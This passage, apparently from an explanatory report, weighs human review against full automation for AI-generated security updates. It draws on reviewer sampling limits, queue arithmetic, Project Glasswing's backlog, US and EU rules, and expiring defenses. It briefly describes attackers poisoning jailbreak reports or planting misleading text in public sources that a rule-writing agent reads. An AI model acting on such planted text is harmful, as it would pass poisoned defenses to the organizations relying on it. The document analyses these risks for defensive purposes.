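Reviewers are also well placed to ask whether the organization can undo an update's effects. The organization can release a quarantined email, but it may not be able to recover a deleted file or restart a crashed computer remotely. In the formula, D has no upper limit if nobody can undo the effects, so such updates deserve review even when p is small.

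A retrained classifier is much harder to judge. Retraining changes many numerical settings at once, and no one can read the difference between two versions, so the reviewer has to rely on examples of the new version's decisions. Suppose the new version wrongly blocks one narrow subject that accounts for one in 1,000 harmless requests. Someone who reads 200 random decisions on harmless requests has only an 18% chance of seeing any request on that subject.

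For a classifier, the reviewer's time is better spent reading a sample of the new training examples and choosing the subjects that the tests must cover, because these checks help against poisoned jailbreak reports. The reviewer can also set limits, such as a maximum increase in false positives for any one group. A program can then compare the new version with the old one and stop the release if it breaks a limit. The reviewer has then approved the conditions for release, not every effect of the classifier. Companies that advertise human approval should say which of the two they mean.

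### More updates than reviewers can read

In the rule, T is the total time an update waits, including time in the queue. Suppose a team can review 20 updates a day and 25 arrive. After 20 working days, 100 updates are waiting, and a new one waits five working days, or about seven calendar days. With that many days of attacks instead of four hours, the rule strongly favors deploying first in the original example.

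Project Glasswing, which uses Anthropic's models to find flaws in important software, has produced a queue of this kind because, as Anthropic acknowledged, people can't check and patch flaws as fast as the models find them. According to Resilient Cyber, the project had disclosed 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers in about a month, and 75 of them had patches. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Five months into the project, only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer, by VulnCheck's calculation, and Anthropic listed 202 as fixed.

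These numbers don't show how dangerous the backlog is. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) calls it strange that so few of the flaws had patches and criticizes Anthropic for not releasing the details. Garrity examined 1,061 published flaws that researchers had found with AI, including some from Anthropic, and only 14 (1.3%) were known to have been exploited, about the same share as for all flaws. More of them may be exploited later, but for now most can wait for an ordinary review.

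Other institutions have also run short of capacity. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that submissions to the US National Vulnerability Database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Since April 2026, the database's staff have prioritized flaws known to be exploited and flaws in software that is critical or used by the federal government. They aim to analyze the known exploited flaws within one business day, and no longer schedule flaws outside these priority groups for immediate analysis.

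A team with a queue of defense updates can release the low-risk ones automatically and have people review the rest. If ten of its 25 daily updates are narrow, easy to undo and free of text from outsiders, only the other 15 need review. This shortens the queue, so the riskier updates wait hours instead of days.

### What official rules require

Recent American rules mainly demand speed. On 10 June 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off lower-risk ones (Binding Operational Directive 26-04; CISA, 2026). HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* describes four criteria: whether the system is exposed, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage the attack would do. The shortest deadline is three days. According to Inside Privacy, the agency cited AI's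 effect on the number of flaws and the time available to fix them as a reason for the change.

FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, requires providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026. A three-day deadline leaves plenty of time for a four-hour review, but not for a week-long queue. All four criteria concern the danger of leaving a flaw open, so they help an agency estimate a in the decision rule, but not p or b.

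*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, an older catalog from the American standards institute NIST, tells organizations to test security patches for side effects before installing them. It also calls for approval of controlled changes, though each organization decides which kinds of change that covers. For antivirus tools, the catalog recommends automatic updates and tells organizations to plan for false positives. It therefore treats signature updates as more routine than software patches, as CrowdStrike did before its 2024 outage.

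Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which excludes most security tools. One high-risk category is safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply or important digital networks. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, so a spam filter at a power company would probably not fall into this category. Recitals guide the interpretation of the law but do not have the force of its articles.

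Some security products could still fall under the duty because the Act also treats systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behavior as high-risk. A tool that scores employees as possible insider threats might qualify if managers use the scores in decisions about them, but a program that only writes malware signatures almost certainly would not.

Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The system's design must let people understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and must help them stay aware that they may rely on it too much. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits. A company could therefore satisfy Article 14 with a person who can only undo an update afterwards.

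Another European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires products to install security updates automatically by default, where suitable, and to let users opt out. This rule concerns the customer's approval, so a vendor can still have every update reviewed before release.

### The case for full automation

Supporters of full automation can argue that attackers already act faster than any reviewer could. Kutscher reports that criminals who break into a network often hand their access to another group, and that the median time before they do so fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes an attacker whose AI agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. A company that needs a person's approval has in effect no defense against such attacks while its reviewers are asleep.

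They can also argue that human review protects less than it appears to. Reviewers miss rare errors, trust confident programs too much and tire under a heavy load, and approval would probably not have prevented most of the Cloudflare and CrowdStrike outages. Limits, tests and staged release can work at any hour and on every update. If these safeguards catch most mistakes, the benefit of approval may be smaller than the certain harm of leaving attacks unblocked. Approval can also give a team a false sense of security, so it may put less effort into rollback.

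This argument is strong for accidental errors that quickly become obvious, since an organization that can release an update in stages and undo it within minutes usually has little reason to wait for a person. It is also strong for temporary measures, such as disconnecting a machine that shows clear signs of a break-in. Disconnecting one laptop unnecessarily is a nuisance, but a delay could let an intruder take over the company's whole network.

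Headlines overstate the evidence that attacks are getting faster. Rapid7 found AI playing an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter of 2026, and its head of intelligence said that AI-driven exploitation "hasn't materialized". Three weeks later, a Google report described at least one case of it. Google's measurements don't show how common such attacks are, and the company used the finding to promote its AI defense product in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026). Garrity counted about 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, almost the same as in the comparable periods of 2024 and 2025.

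Automation is hardest to justify when attackers can write the reports and the harm would stay hidden. Google Cloud describes an agent that writes new detection rules and tests them on artificial events before an attack happens. These tests can show that a rule catches what it should, but not how it would affect a customer's ordinary activity or whether someone has planted misleading text in the public sources the agent reads. Faster automatic checks of the same kind would not fix this, because the attacker can design the update to pass them.

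For these cases, a company can sometimes deploy an update first and have a person review it before a fixed expiry time. In the earlier example, a poisoned filter cost $2,000 an hour and went unnoticed for 30 days. If the filter expired after 24 hours unless a reviewer renewed it, the expected loss from deploying first would fall from $72,000 to $2,400, compared with $38,000 for waiting. The reviewer would also have a day's record of what the filter had blocked, which is better evidence than a test on old traffic.

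If defenses expire, one that stops a real attack can lapse because the reviewer is busy. This matters little for a block on one internet address, since the program can ban the address again when the attack resumes. The time limit also does not help if a reviewer renews a poisoned filter without noticing the harm. Expiry does not suit software patches, because removing one would reopen a flaw that attackers could by then have learned about from the patch.
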